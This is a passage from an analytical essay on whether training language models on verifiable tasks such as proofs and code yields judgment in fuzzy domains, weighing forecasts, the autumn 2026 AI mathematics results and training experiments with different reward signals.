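Patel doubts that this approach can automate whole jobs. At a dinner, a biologist mentioned that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that nobody will find it worthwhile to build one training pipeline for how a particular lab prepares its slides and another for the lab's next small task. Most jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day, and the tasks change. The number of domains *i* would then be practically endless,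 and most would never get a *T*ᵢ.

A reader's comment beneath the essay offers a more optimistic version, in which AI agents build the practice environments. A large organisation of agents could notice which skills its customers were missing, put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work on environments, and train on the results. The AI might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, it could still learn the job sooner. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, since no one can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

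In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, even though they see a "growing chasm" between how models perform on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their position therefore differs from confinement, although the two are easy to confuse. For their model of progress they point to an earlier essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which leaves open how soon more targeted training and better scaffolds (the software that organises an agent's work) could make up for agents' lack of judgment. This is consistent with both partial transfer and domain-by-domain progress, and neither essay gives grounds for choosing between them.

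### Could faster research supply what training doesn't?

People who hold the research feedback account can accept that today's models lack judgment and that today's training won't provide it. What matters to them is that skill at verifiable tasks speeds up AI research, and that faster research will find better methods. Suppose *s*(*t*) is the speed of AI research compared with its speed without help from AI. Then, in the simplest form,

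*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ / *s*(*t*)

where *d*₀ is the doubling time without that help. As *V* grows, *s* rises and *d* shrinks. *F* stays low until researchers, human or artificial, find the missing method, and then it jumps.

Patel thinks the missing method is continual learning, the ability to learn from experience on the job as an employee does. He expects human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He finds it "super implausible" that models without a child's basic learning abilities will work out how to build a human-like learner, a problem people have struggled with for most of a century.

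The comment beneath his essay replies that agents wouldn't need such a flash of insight if they could speed up the usual process considerably. If they did almost all the coding and were fairly good at analysing results and suggesting experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3.

That is roughly a fivefold speed-up, and whether it is possible depends on how much of the work stays slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when a share *q* of the work becomes *k* times faster:

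*s* = 1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*k*)

If AI makes half of all research work 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it does so for 90% of the work, the speed-up is about ninefold. The fivefold speed-up requires about 81%. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses this law to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of the suitable parts would make little difference overall if many bottlenecks remain. That holds if the fuzzy parts of research take up around half of the work, but not if they take up a tenth. The essay accepts that AI can speed up narrow work, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubts that this will lead to broad self-improvement.

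Favaro and Clark of Anthropic argue that research feedback would still make progress compound if Claude never acquired good research taste, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People would spend their time choosing directions, which is a small share of the work, and each would steer far more work than before. Of their three scenarios, they think this is probably where things are heading. So Anthropic could still expect fast progress even if Ord is right about the plateau.

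### Which accounts can be true together

Under broad transfer, *F* keeps pace with *V*; under partial transfer, it improves but falls further and further behind; under confinement, it stands still. At most one of these accounts can be right about a single fuzzy skill over a given period, but each could be right about different skills. For instance, a model's taste in software design might keep pace with *V* while its choice of research directions hardly improves.

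If gains stay confined to the domains where models are trained, developers can improve fuzzy skills through training only one domain at a time. Domain-by-domain progress is also compatible with partial transfer. Toner combines the two, guessing that developers will learn to grade some further domains and that spillover will make small sets of examples enough for the rest. If transfer is fully broad, most of the money spent on practice environments for particular jobs would only speed up gains that would have come anyway.

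Research feedback can accompany any of the other four. When it accompanies confinement, the outcome depends heavily on whether the new method ever arrives. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* describes a "sleepwalking Singularity" in which it doesn't. Language models take over research on language models, which is possible because a computer can check most of that research's results, such as whether a benchmark score went up. When an agent gets stuck, the system discards the attempt and starts another. Progress then quickly reaches the limit of what language models can do. *V* becomes enormous, but the models still can't come up with new ideas and *F* never jumps.

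The essay gives the more dramatic versions of this scenario a probability of 5%. It gives a combined 80% to models that can't automate even this research and to versions of the scenario in which the limit is disappointing. Another 5% goes to the view that today's models are already generally intelligent and will improve steadily, which is close to broad transfer. The remaining 10% is for models suddenly acquiring general intelligence as they grow, with no new method, which none of the five accounts covers. Until that happened, the data would look just as they would under confinement.

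### What forecast dates leave out

Published dates for advanced AI run from 2027 into the 2040s, but a forecaster's date does not necessarily show which account they favor. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* described AI speeding up AI research. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because the time horizons METR measures were growing faster than the group had assumed.

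By August the group had doubts about using horizons this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

Their latest dates are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development down. They mean the point at which a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The forecast changed after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing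 at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. It is thus a forecast about AI speeding up AI research, and it depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate.

A forecast date also depends on what is being forecast. A superhuman AI researcher would automate one kind of work, at companies that are doing all they can to automate it. Automating every desk job is much harder. Someone who holds the domain-by-domain account could predict 2027 for the first and, say, 2050 for the second without contradiction, because they expect a good training signal for AI research very soon and one for the last few professions only decades later.

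People with nearly opposite accounts can also arrive at similar dates. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander thinks that fuzzy abilities are keeping pace, and his median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. Patel, who thinks companies are teaching skills one at a time because models generalise poorly, wrote in December 2025 that he expects AI able to automate 95% of such jobs within a decade or two. Ruthenis expects language models never to reach that level, but guesses in *A Bear Case* that the few missing insights are 5 to 15 years away, or between 2030 and 2040. All three expect very capable AI in the 2030s or early 2040s, but they disagree about what today's models will be doing in 2028.

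A late date can also come from a belief about *V* alone. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, argues that at least one of three things must be true: models will master the benchmarks without becoming generally intelligent, the fast pace will soon slow, or general intelligence will arrive in the late 2020s. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning cheaply. That would delay everything, regardless of how much transfer there is. METR's November figures show no clear sign of a slowdown so far.

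The accounts differ much more in what they imply for the next few years. The table treats each account separately, and a combination of accounts would draw on more than one row.

| Account | Gap between *V* and *F* | Fuzzy domains without their own training | Need for human help | Pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad transfer | Constant ratio while *d* is steady | Improve as fast as verifiable ones, after a delay | Falls everywhere, eventually even for choosing goals | Rises as models' judgment catches up |
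| Partial transfer | Keeps widening, at once or as *F* nears its ceiling | Improve slowly or level off | Agents do longer pieces of work, but people still set directions and judge results | Rises until human judgment is the bottleneck |
| Confinement | Widens about as fast as *V* grows | Hardly change | Stays high for anything fuzzy | Engineering gets faster, but new ideas still come from people |
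| Domain-by-domain | Narrows in one domain at a time | Hardly change until developers build a training signal | Drops in trained domains only | Depends on whether developers find a signal for research judgment |
| Research feedback | Widens at an increasing rate, then narrows abruptly | Hardly change, then many improve at once | Stays high for fuzzy work until the jump, then drops quickly | Accelerates before fuzzy abilities improve |

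## Why might judgment grow out of training on verifiable tasks, and why might it not?

The five accounts disagree mainly about whether a model can acquire judgment from training that never grades judgment directly. Mathematics is a good place to look for an answer, because a computer can check a finished proof but finding one takes judgment throughout. In the autumn of 2026, models found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

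### Can hard proofs teach taste?

A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a theorem. One argument for transfer concerns how a model learns to pick good ones:

1. A very hard theorem has far too many possible lemmas for a model to try them all.
2. A model that regularly proves such theorems must therefore have a sense of which lemmas are worth trying.
3. Training on finished proofs makes the choices behind them more likely, even though nobody grades those choices.
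4. Long verifiable tasks therefore teach taste.

Suppose the model has to pick one of 20 plausible lemmas at ten points in a proof, and only one works each time. There are 20^10 possible routes, or about 10 trillion. If the model has enough taste to narrow each choice down to two, there are only 1,024. Easy problems don't create this pressure to develop taste, because someone who gives a model a list of short lemmas to prove has already decided which lemmas matter.

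The best reply is that this is only one kind of taste. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste, which it compares to picking what mountain to climb, from tactical taste. Choosing lemmas is tactical, because someone else has picked the theorem and a lemma is good if it helps to prove it. A mathematician deciding what to work on for the next five years has no such test.

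Supporters of transfer can answer that the difference is one of degree. A proof that takes months has intermediate goals so large that each is a research problem, and research directions usually serve some larger goal too, such as a cure for a disease. This is plausible, but training can use the result of an attempted proof as soon as the proof is checked, while it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good one. Even in mathematics, a model would need many finished proofs to learn which choices mattered, because training credits the useless lemmas in a successful proof as much as the good ones.

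### Does pretraining already supply the judgment?

Another argument for transfer starts with pretraining text, which contains a great deal of human judgment in book reviews, editors' corrections and arguments over which experiment to run next. A model that predicts such text well must have picked up some of the judgment behind it. Reinforcement learning is good at strengthening what a model already does occasionally. If both premises hold, a modest amount of training might bring out good judgment even in fields where no computer can check the results.

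But the text contains bad judgment as well as good. To favour the good, training needs a grader who can tell them apart, and fuzzy domains have few such graders. The small, hand-picked sets of examples that Toner had in mind would be one way around this. Text also tends to record conclusions without the thinking that led to them. Published papers seldom describe the ideas their authors dropped after a week, though knowing when to drop an idea is a large part of taste.

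The premise that RLVR only brings out abilities that pretraining left in the model can also support the opposite conclusion, that its gains will end where those abilities end. Some supporters of confinement draw this conclusion because they think reinforcement learning makes a model better at using memorised patterns without giving it a new way of thinking.

### What if the model almost never succeeds?

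The argument that hard proofs teach taste assumes that the model sometimes completes a hard proof. Its critics see a catch-22 here:

1. RLVR can reinforce only solutions that the model sometimes produces.
2. The more steps a task has, the less often the model gets all of them right.
3. A model without taste will almost never prove a theorem that requires taste.
4. Training therefore has nothing to reinforce, and the taste never develops.

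Suppose a proof takes 500 steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the proof about once in 150 tries (0.99^500, or about 0.7%). If the model trained on groups of eight attempts, about 95% of groups would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. A developer could have the model attempt the same problem several hundred times and would probably get a success or two. But the model would complete a proof of 1,000 steps only once in about 23,000 tries, and one of 2,000 steps once in more than 500 million.

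The table gives the chance of completing the whole proof for different lengths and levels of reliability.

| Reliability per step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

The most important reply is to train on tasks of rising difficulty. It relies on the fact that cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the model handle proofs ten times as long with the same success rate. A model that is 99% reliable per step completes 61% of 50-step proofs, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. If training raises that completion rate to 95%, the model must be about 99.9% reliable per step, so it will complete about 60% of 500-step proofs. The developer can then train it on those and repeat the process.

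The developer could also give partial credit. If it divides the 500-step proof into ten stages and rewards the model for each stage completed, the average attempt gets through about 1.5 stages. Almost every group of eight will then contain attempts with different scores, which is enough for training.

Better starting models help too. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% raises the success rate on 500-step proofs from 0.7% to about 8%. Solutions may also be easier to reach than they look. Even a tiny model with 70 million parameters does surprisingly well on competition problems if it gets 10,000 tries at each. This is weaker evidence about long proofs, though, because a model can sometimes guess the right final number but can't guess a long proof.

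The example also overstates the problem by treating every mistake as fatal. If the model notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes 61% of 500-step proofs. Mistakes are easier to notice and repair in mathematics and programming than elsewhere, because a proof checker or a test suite detects many of them.

All these replies work well if a long proof is a string of similar steps, but less well if 499 steps are routine and one needs an idea that the model would propose once in a million tries. Training on shorter proofs makes the routine steps more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily make the idea any more likely. Partial credit can help the model reach the point where it needs the idea, but not find the idea itself.

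Another weakness of partial credit is that someone has to decide which intermediate results deserve it. If the developer lists the right lemmas, the model doesn't learn to choose them. If the model gets credit for any lemma that a proof checker accepts, it will learn to prove easy and useless ones. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, observes that logic doesn't distinguish among true theorems, and that people give them their significance. A proof checker can therefore confirm a lemma but can't measure its significance.

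Much depends on whether difficulty rises gradually. Training can improve a model a great deal if there is always a slightly harder problem that the model sometimes solves, but it will stall if some ideas have no easier related problems to learn from first. Some supporters of confinement expected training on ever longer tasks to stop working beyond a certain point, or to need steeply growing amounts of computing power for each small extension.

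### What did the results of autumn 2026 show?

Recent results in mathematics have tested that expectation. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. By August it had ten more results on long-standing problems, which it described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). On October 6, it released 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

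According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, which is about 6% of those it was working on, and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

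In November, Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and two other proofs settled a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The conjecture holds that the permanent takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant, a similar-looking formula. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of it on the same day, with slightly different bounds, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

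These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the argument from rare success. Some of the theorems had resisted experts for decades, and a model that had to stumble on proofs by chance would have needed an enormous number of tries. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. These took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, the total would be only about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Some results, including the October one on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure.

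We don't know how the model became this good, because OpenAI hasn't described its training. Training on gradually harder problems may have been enough, or OpenAI may have found a better method. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained about the lack of detail the day after the release. On the evidence available, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever".

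The proofs themselves reveal more about the model's judgment. Among the 372 problems was Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can do it unless a whole class of notoriously hard problems also has fast algorithms. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, and this one differed from the two she mentioned as familiar, the long code and the short code.

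Other proofs also took unexpected approaches. Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers is whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. It had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers inside the fractions, and according to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof does without such a definition. Aaronson lists a faster method of multiplying matrices that takes a completely different approach from earlier ones.

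Some successes did not need a new idea. The result on the zeta function ruled out zeros in parts of the region where mathematicians had previously been unable to do so. The 199-page paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two of the solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative.

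Sauer's example fits the view that models succeed by remembering more tricks than any person and trying them in more places. The new code in the Unique Games proof fits that view less well, unless analyzing the proof shows that the code is a combination of known parts. Either way, the model had to choose promising approaches from a huge number of possibilities, so the results support the claim that hard proofs require tactical taste and that models can acquire it.

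They are much less informative about strategic taste. People had already posed the problems, often decades earlier, and decided they were worth solving. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Nobody asked the model to do this in October, so its success rate at finding good conjectures is unknown rather than low.

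There are some hints that models might be able to pose their own research problems. The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other new results from the same release. If the model came up with those results in order to solve the problem, it was setting itself research-sized goals, but this is unclear because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. In an earlier project, an AI agent took a modest step towards posing new problems. After solving one of Erdős's problems, it also led a generalisation of the problem, which became a research paper.

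Braverman argues that AI can help to explore and evaluate questions but can't decide what matters to mathematicians. This is a claim about who has the authority to decide, so it has little bearing on whether training on verifiable tasks produces judgment. It would hold even if a model were excellent at predicting which conjectures mathematicians will find fruitful, because they could still insist on choosing for themselves.

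Writing was one fuzzy skill that visibly lagged behind. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she found its citations often irrelevant and confusing. In the Proofs and Prompts collection, Henry Wilton wrote after a cursory look that the quality of the write-ups varied wildly. Explaining proofs is part of a mathematician's work, but a proof checker doesn't reward it. OpenAI may not have tried very hard to train for it, though, so the bad writing is only weak evidence that the model couldn't have learned to do better.

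### Does practice work when the world reacts?

Other people's responses matter a great deal in most jobs, but they don't affect whether a proof is correct. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this difference will hold models back. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), he compares their training to that of robots, starting with one from the company Figure that learned to walk in a simulation. Figure collected years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment.

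Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way. The floor hardly reacts when a robot walks on it, but a hammer moves in the hand, and the simulation has to get all the forces and friction right. If it is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulation. Roboticists call the difference between the two worlds the sim-to-real gap. Lee's argument about office work goes roughly like this:

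1. Models improve very fast at a task when developers can reproduce it accurately in a training environment.
2. Developers can do this for Go, programming and mathematics, because they have exact rules.
3. Almost every white-collar job involves other people and the wider world, which nobody can simulate accurately.
4. Fast progress in programming and mathematics will therefore not spread to most white-collar jobs in the next year or two.

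But Lee's hammer example also suggests that language models may need much less simulated practice than a robot that starts from nothing. In the 2017 experiment he describes, a simulated hand learned an awkward grip from trial and error alone, and a better one from a method that added human demonstrations. Pretraining gives language models a vast number of demonstrations of how people argue, negotiate and complain.

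Developers can also have one model play the customer while another practises on it. This can go wrong in the same way as the hammer example: a model might learn a sales pitch that always works on the simulated customer but annoys real ones, and more training would only make it use the pitch more. Companies can correct this with data from real customers, which is slower and more expensive to collect.

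Lee's argument is strongest against the idea that developers can train models directly for every job. It doesn't rule out that skills from mathematics and programming carry over to jobs that nobody can simulate. Lee observes that lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI, but it hasn't transformed their professions as it has programming. That could mean that little carries over, but we would also expect a delay if skills transferred broadly, and professions may be slow to adopt new tools.

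Dwarkesh Patel rejects the last explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. Patel thinks a model as capable as a person should be even easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes. He concludes that the models lack something important that employees have.

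### Can a model learn the job on the job?

Patel thinks models lack continual learning. Since developers can't prepare a model for every small, changing task in every workplace, it would have to learn these tasks as people do, from experience and a few words of feedback. Models have no robust way to do that, so he expects them to fall short in most jobs, however well they do on the tasks they were trained for.

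The premise most likely to change is that models can't learn this way. The reader who commented on Patel's essay suggests that a model might learn during a job by keeping notes, without any change to its parameters. Practice in enough different environments could teach it to work things out in unfamiliar situations, much as pretraining gave models common sense. Verifiable tasks could supply some of that practice. For instance, a developer could put an agent into thousands of unfamiliar codebases and reward it only when it fixed the problem it found.

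METR's time horizons can't show whether this works, because they compare agents with skilled people who are new to a project. METR's maintainers had a large advantage over outside contractors, which shows how much familiarity can help. To test Patel's claim, someone would have to keep an agent working on one project for months and see whether it caught up.

Notes should work best for tasks that a newcomer could take over at any time. A Lean proof is a good example, since everything the model has established so far is on the page, and a fresh copy can continue from there. It is much harder to take over from a manager who has spent two years learning whom to trust and which rules everyone ignores. Much of that knowledge is never written down, and its parts depend on one another, so a model would have to take a great many of them into account at once. Success in mathematics is therefore poor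 evidence against Patel's view.

### What about events that short training never shows?

Long projects also run into trouble that short ones usually escape, such as a recession, a rival's new product or the discovery that a contractor has been faking results for months. Suppose one kind of upheaval happens about once every five years, or once in 1,250 working days. A one-day task has a 0.08% chance of encountering it, and a one-year project has an 18% chance. With ten independent kinds of upheaval, each equally rare, a one-year project has about an 86% chance of encountering at least one.

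The objection is that success in long work depends on making plans that survive such upheavals, and that a model trained on short tasks rarely has to make them. It would meet any one kind of upheaval about eight times in 10,000 one-day tasks. Since each task would end the same day, it would never see whether its response had worked out six months later.

Developers can add upheavals to the training, as flight instructors put engine failures into simulators. That works for the events they think of. The training data also describes far more crashes, wars and bankruptcies than any person has lived through, which could make models better than people at recognising an unusual situation. And a long project is easier in one way, because it leaves time to notice a mistake, get help and try something else.

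None of this helps much with unprecedented events. Generals study past wars closely and still get the next one wrong, because the circumstances are new and the enemy adapts. But people are bad at handling such events too, and few have succeeded through several upheavals in a row. This is a reason to doubt that training on short tasks will make models reliable in war or business strategy. To show that models will do worse than people, someone would also have to identify something people learn from rare events that a model can't learn by reading about them.

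## What do training experiments show about transfer to fuzzy tasks?

Nobody outside OpenAI can trace the skills behind its October proofs to particular parts of the model's training. Researchers can do this with smaller models by training copies of one model in different ways and giving each copy the same tests.

### Mathematics practice against chat practice

A model trained on mathematics usually differs in two ways from one trained on conversation. It is given different prompts, and it is rewarded for correct answers instead of for high scores from a reward model. If one of them does better, it is hard to know which difference was responsible. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts for each copy.

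The prompts came from three collections: competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), and ordinary chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. For the mathematics and web questions, the researchers could base the reward either on whether the final answer was correct or on the score from a reward model that never saw the correct answer. The chat requests had no correct answers, so only the reward model could grade them.

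The table shows some of the results as percentages. MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which test conversation, a larger language model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
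| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All the trained models did about equally well at mathematics and programming. Only about 4% of the chat prompts involved mathematics, yet the model trained on them nearly matched the one trained only on mathematics. On the harder AIME problems, the mathematics-trained model kept a small lead, 14.3% to 11.7%. The models differed widely in conversation. Those trained with answer checks scored between 30 and 35 on AlpacaEval, while the one trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 61.

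The mathematics run's AlpacaEval score also levelled off early, at 27.2 after five passes through the prompts, 29.7 after ten and 29.9 after 15. More data might not have helped, since another group's model of the same size scored 30.3 after training with answer checks on 46 times as many web questions. The chat run scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 after the same numbers of passes and showed no sign of levelling off.

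Even the early gain from mathematics practice may have had little to do with conversational skill. Before training, a quarter of the model's Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, and after mathematics practice only 3% did. A model that learns to finish its answers will win more comparisons on any topic. Yin and colleagues repeated some of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Training with answer checks raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to about 23, while chat practice raised it to 35.1.

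A run with just 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain on MATH500 and all of the gain on HumanEval, which suggests that chat training improved mathematics and programming mostly by bringing out skills the model already had from pretraining. About a quarter of the chat prompts concerned technology and computing, so the programming gain wasn't all transfer.

One of the runs bears on Toner's question about Deep Research, whether a model trained heavily on mathematics and code needs only a little training to learn something new. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on chat. The mathematics gave it no clear advantage over a model trained on chat alone. It scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, against 79.4 for the chat-only model, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval, against 61.2.

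Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, found the same asymmetry with a different model, Qwen2.5-3B, and a different reward for open-ended answers. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems raised the model's average score from 46.1 to 51.9 on six mathematics tests and from 9.6 to 22.6 on five open-ended tests. Training on 10,000 open-ended prompts instead raised these averages to 49.8 and 31.1. With half of each, the model reached 51.9 and 30.7, so developers may not have to give up much of one skill to get the other.

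Neither experiment tests the argument that hard proofs teach taste, because competition problems are much shorter than those proofs. Yin and colleagues limited practice answers to 3,072 tokens, turned off the model's extended reasoning and gave it no tools or long tasks. Their open-ended tests are fuzzy in that the quality of a reply is a matter of judgment, but people can judge a chat reply as soon as they read it, which they can't do with a research direction.

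### Grading answers that have no key

If practice at verifiable tasks doesn't carry over, developers need a training signal for the fuzzy task itself. The usual one is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model misses whatever the raters didn't notice, such as a false claim they would have had to look up. It also learns their biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Jiang and colleagues found that answers kept getting longer during training with a reward model. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the typical AlpacaEval answer was 729 tokens after chat practice and about 440 after practice with answer checks. Length doesn't explain the whole difference in quality, though. When Arena-Hard's scoring discounted length and formatting, chat practice's lead over mathematics practice fell only from 15 points to 14.

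A rubric makes the grading more explicit. A person or, often, another language model writes a checklist for each prompt, and a grader model decides which items an answer satisfies. Suppose the task is a memo on whether to close a shop, and the checklist asks for the costs, the effect on staff and a clear recommendation. A model can earn full marks with a sentence on each and still recommend the wrong thing. The checklist could include the right recommendation, but only if its writer knows it.

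Jiang and colleagues tested several signals on the same model with the same 10,000 prompts, which makes them easy to compare:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Average on five open-ended tests |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 |
| Imitating reference answers | 26.7 |
| Rubric | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 |
| Keywords and style from reference answers | 31.1 |

The rubric did no better than the reward model here, and both were only slightly better than imitation. Rubrics may be more useful for long work, where a simple preference between two results gives a model little to learn from. *KLong* (2026) built a system that generates training tasks and rubrics automatically, then trained an agent for very long tasks by reinforcement learning with longer and longer time limits. The agent did much better than strong competitors on very long tasks and also improved on other coding tasks.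 This transfer was within programming, where much of a rubric can refer to things a computer could check.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, in the last row of the table, uses good answers that already exist. For each prompt, a language model picks out the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each point. The content score for a key point is

score = (length of the longest run of keywords in the same order) / (number of keywords in the longer list)

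where the run may skip keywords, and the two lists are the keywords found in the reference and in the new answer, repeats included. Small programs check the style, for example the length and the formatting, and the reward is the average of content and style.

For a question about treating a burn, the keywords might be "cool water", "twenty minutes", "cling film" and "doctor". An answer that has all of them except "twenty minutes", in the same order, scores 3/4. An answer that repeats the whole list five times scores 4/20, because only four of its 20 keywords match in order. This penalty for repetition was essential. When the researchers counted only the share of keywords that appeared, the model learned to write extremely long answers that mentioned everything, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

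The score still doesn't check how an answer uses its keywords. Someone who advises against cool water, says to wait twenty minutes, forbids cling film and says a doctor isn't needed gets full marks for content. The score also rewards resemblance to the reference, so a better answer that makes a different point loses marks. This matters little for small models learning from a stronger one, but it would be a serious problem for a model that is supposed to surpass its teachers.

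Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned the fuzzy task into one with an answer key:

1. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing collections, each with one answer that raters had preferred and one that they had rejected.
2. They showed the model the prompt and both answers in random order.
3. The model reasoned about which was better and picked one.
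4. A program rewarded the choice if it matched the raters' preference.

Learning to choose improved the model's writing. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 32.7 on seven open-ended benchmarks before training, 37.5 after training with a reward model and 40.8 after training mostly on the choices. For a model of the same size that hadn't learned to reason at length, training mostly on the choices beat training with the reward model by only half a point. The method may therefore depend on reasoning skills from earlier training, perhaps on mathematics and code. If so, training on verifiable tasks could help indirectly, by making a model better at learning from other signals.

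A model trained only to write A or B loses the ability to write anything longer. Answers became so short that Zhang and colleagues had to add some ordinary prompts graded by a reward model. The check also doesn't assess the model's own writing. A model can choose correctly for a poor reason, such as picking the longer answer if raters tended to prefer longer ones, and random guessing is right half the time.

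### Letting time do the grading

Some questions that call for judgment today will have a clear answer next month. Forecasters often grade their predictions on such questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about politics, business and other news. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date and gave four separate forecasts for each question. Another model, with access to later news, had established what happened. Forecasts that did better than the average of the four became more likely. (The reward was a relative of the Brier score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily.)

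On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. On questions generated in the same way as the training set, the score improved by 19%. The model also overtook a version of Qwen3 seven times its size. However, its starting point was weak, since 0.247 is barely better than answering 50% every time. The researchers also work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company that developed the method.

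An earlier experiment by the same company better shows how far this is from good human forecasting. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The best version scored 0.190, where lower is better, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

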